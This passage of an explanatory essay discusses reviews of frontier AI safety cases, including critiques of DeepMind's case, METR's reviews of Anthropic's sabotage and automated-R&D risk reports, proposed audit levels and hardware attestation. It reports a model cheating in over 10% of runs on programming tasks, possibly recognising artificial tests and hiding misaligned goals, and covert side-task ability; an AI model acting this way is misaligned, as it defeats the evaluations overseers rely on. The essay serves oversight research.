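Barrett and colleagues judged DeepMind's safety case by the standard for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to make one or meant it as research. If it was only research, some of their complaints, such as the lack of a full hazard analysis, are less serious. But DeepMind cited the case in the document it published about Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it was reasonable to ask whether the argument could support a decision to deploy. The reviewers also praised DeepMind for setting out its argument clearly and publishing its tests.

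DeepMind explained what it meant by its main claim before the review began, and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. Its own paper had already acknowledged ten of the 20 defeaters the reviewers list, including that a model may act too fast for people to oversee and that the human scores used for comparison were few and noisy. DeepMind thought the case would hold for the near future anyway. The reviewers objected that it neither estimated the remaining risk nor explained why that risk was acceptable.

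The team members raised many of the main doubts when they first read the case on their own, and those with more experience of AI and safety engineering raised more. A company that can't wait three months could therefore learn a lot from a few experienced readers in much less time.

DeepMind extended the case only to immediate successors of the model within four months, so it was always going to expire. The reviewers point out that situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth, such as planning, make a model more useful, so developers are trying to improve the abilities that the case says the model lacks. In a later paper, Barrett and colleagues say that inability arguments will probably stop working for the most capable models.

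### Reviewers with more access

Anthropic has given outsiders a much closer look. In its risk reports, it argues, among other things, that its models are very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. It has asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, to review several of these reports.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees with Anthropic that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft of its internal review and sample data from its tests. METR also interviewed staff and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. An earlier draft of METR's review raised 17 minor and six significant issues. After Anthropic revised its report and answered questions, the final version raised nine minor and three significant ones.

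METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, also accepts Anthropic's conclusion that the risk is "very low but not negligible". But METR was uncertain about one of the report's four main claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. METR thought the model might recognise artificial tests, and it had found the model cheating in more than 10% of runs on one set of long programming tasks.

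METR also criticised how Anthropic had judged the model's abilities. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Five of them had originally said this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR could not tell how much pressure they had felt.

Private answers sometimes eased one of METR's concerns and raised another. One of Anthropic's tests measured how well Opus 4.6 could carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic privately told METR that this test had methodological problems and that the model was probably less capable than the published result suggested. Readers of the public report did not have this information. It made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report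 had unnoticed problems.

Anthropic responded to the review mostly by changing its report. METR sent a draft on 25 February 2026, Anthropic sent back a revised report on 3 March, and METR dropped two significant and six minor issues as a result. The exchange took a few weeks. The team that reviewed DeepMind's case spent some of its three months reconstructing information that a developer could have supplied, such as a description of the system.

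METR got better access for its Opus 4.6 review on the condition that Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic did not use the veto, but METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. METR wants future checks to be limited to removing sensitive information. Many of its judgements also depend on what Anthropic told it, so a developer willing to lie could mislead reviewers who work this way.

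### A true conclusion with too little support

METR was more critical of another Anthropic report from February 2026, in which Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 or a weaker model had very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. The report again relied on a small staff survey, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought that AI could speed up AI research a great deal before automating it completely, a possibility the argument did not cover.

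METR nevertheless agreed with the conclusion because of evidence from outside the report, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. In the sabotage review, it also said it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

It is reasonable to treat a few uneventful weeks after release as evidence about whether the model is dangerous, though they are weak evidence about rare catastrophes. They can't justify the decision to release it, because nobody had that evidence at the time. A safety case has to justify a decision before people make it, even if its conclusion turns out to be true.

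Reviews can also arrive after a developer has built a model that the reviewed report doesn't cover. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic's report does not apply to the more capable Claude Mythos Preview. For its later report on that model, Anthropic planned to show the redacted text to some external reviewers and ask whether the redactions were appropriate.

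Outside review is still far from routine. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, could have requested an external review of the August 2026 report but had not. Feakins and colleagues say that none of the research they list on safety cases for AI alignment has been formally peer reviewed.

### What outsiders can check again

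*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of audit for frontier developers. Its cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length | What auditors would do | What they could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Run their own tests and read some internal documents | Concealment, and abilities that are hard to bring out | $300,000 to $600,000 |
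| 2 | Months | Also rerun some of the company's tests and interview staff in several departments | Problems in areas they did not sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years | Inspect every model and monitor training and use continuously | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Also verify the hardware and inspect sites without warning | Entirely new ways to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

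A higher level means more confidence in the auditors' findings. It doesn't mean the company is safer, because auditors could be very confident that its safeguards are poor.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described level 1 as the best current practice and expected level 2 to become feasible by the middle of the year. They thought levels 3 and 4 might be possible in 2027 with significant investment. METR's reviews of Anthropic don't fit neatly into one level. Their use of internal documents and staff interviews resembles level 2, but the review of Opus 4.6 took only weeks, and METR relied on its own measurements instead of rerunning Anthropic's tests.

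Rerunning a company's tests can reveal that it made a mistake or published only its best results, but not that the tests were poor. If an auditor reran the robot's judge on the same 10,000 replies, the judge would probably flag the same eight and miss the same seven. Other people can repeat the tests DeepMind published, but nine of the eleven on situational awareness would still be nearly identical to one another. An auditor who has money to rerun old tests or write new ones, but not both, will often learn more by writing new ones.

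An auditor also has to know that the model it tested is the one people use. At level 2, auditors would record statistical patterns in the tested model's output and compare them with those of the deployed model. This gives good evidence against an accidental mix-up, but someone determined to cheat might be able to imitate the patterns.

### Proof that a model produced a result

Cryptography can give stronger evidence of which model produced a result. In one approach, called hardware attestation, the process would go roughly like this:

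1. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the model, which is a short number computed from all its weights. Changing even one weight would almost certainly change the fingerprint.
2. The auditor chooses the test questions after the developer has published the fingerprint, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them.
3. A secure chip computes the fingerprint of the model it has loaded, then runs the test.
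4. The chip signs a record of the fingerprint, the questions and the answers with a secret key that never leaves the chip.
5. The auditor checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the model in use.

If all this works, the auditor knows that the stated model gave the stated answers, even without seeing the weights. The auditor still has to trust the chip, its maker and the software that runs the test. Cryptographic proofs that a computation was carried out correctly remove the need to trust the chip, but producing them for large models takes a great deal of computation.

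For their fourth level, Brundage and colleagues want formally verified software for these records and would destroy hardware samples to look for signs of tampering. Less ambitious tools already exist. OpenMined, which makes privacy software, has tried out secure chips for joint tests with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

A signed record shows that nobody changed the model or the result (integrity), but not that the test measures what the safety case needs (validity). For example, a perfect record of the robot's log would prove which judge graded the replies, but the grades could still be wrong. A developer could also run a test 20 times and publish only the best signed result, unless the chip kept a tamper-proof log of every run.

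Cryptography is therefore most useful against a dishonest developer. Cryptographically signing every test result would not have fixed any of the main problems that the reviewers found in DeepMind's case.

### What the person who decides has to understand

The hospital manager who approves the robot can't repeat all this work. In their August 2026 paper on understanding, Barrett and colleagues allow decision-makers to rely on other people for parts of a safety case. They call this warranted deference if the decision-maker knows what role each part plays and can give good reasons to trust the people who understand it. Direct grasp means being able to explain and defend the part oneself.

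They also ask decision-makers to keep a register of what they don't understand. For each entry, the manager would record how well she understands it and whether her decision depends on understanding it. Her register might look like this:

| Part of the case | Her understanding | Does her decision depend on it? | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual steps of the braking proof | Only their role | No, only on the result of the check | Records the gap |
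| Amount of grip that the proof assumes | Partial | Yes | Has an engineer explain it before she decides |
| Calculation of the judge's error rates | Only its role | Yes | Relies on a statistician and records why |

If her decision depends on something she doesn't understand and has no good reason to trust, she should not approve the robot yet. She should also record any general unease about the case and look for its cause.

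The register lets a reviewer challenge each entry. One weakness is that deference can pass through many people. Barrett and colleagues describe a chief executive who relies on a technology chief, who relies on a head of research, who relies on safety engineers. If trust at each link has a 5% chance of being misplaced, the chance that it is misplaced somewhere in the chain could be as high as 15%. They leave open how a chief executive without the relevant expertise could show that such trust is justified, and how much a decision-maker should understand personally.

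For the trial with an imaginary robotics company, a team of four, with a research leader and the method's developer, spent 12 weeks on the company's case and on a second, more speculative argument about the dangers of advanced AI. The company's AI agent was based on Gemini 2.5, so the team first tried to build on DeepMind's safety case. That case was little use because it relied on oversight inside Google, which customers don't get with the model. The company also wanted to keep losses from faulty code below $10 million, a hundredth of the $1 billion that the earlier reviewers had counted as severe.

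The trial showed that the method can change a decision. The team gave up on approving the AI agent and instead considered whether to invest in better controls and more evidence. Writing down what they understood also led some members to admit gaps in their understanding, although they had worked on the case themselves. But the team didn't try its tests of understanding, had no evidence yet for the new controls, and never estimated the remaining doubt. The trial also had no comparison group, so it can't show that people who use the method make better decisions.

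### Whether reliability is enough

Someone could reply that this understanding is unnecessary. Patients want the robot not to hit them, and if it is reliable enough, it doesn't matter to them whether the manager can explain why. Doctors used general anaesthetics successfully for generations without knowing how they worked. Hales similarly valued a mathematical proof's reliability over its readability. It might also do more good for the maker to spend time on testing than for the manager to spend it learning to explain the case.

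This argument is convincing when people can measure reliability directly, as they can for replies to spoken commands. The manager doesn't need to know how the language model works, as long as someone tells her when the measurements may no longer apply because the model or its use has changed.

It is much less convincing for failures that are too rare or too harmful to count in advance. Nobody can test a frontier model by waiting to see how often it causes a catastrophe, so confidence in its reliability has to come from an argument like DeepMind's. Someone has to understand that argument well enough to find its mistakes. The manager doesn't have to be that person, but if she relies on outside reviewers, she should know what the developer let them see, whether it could stop them from publishing, and which of their objections it has not answered.
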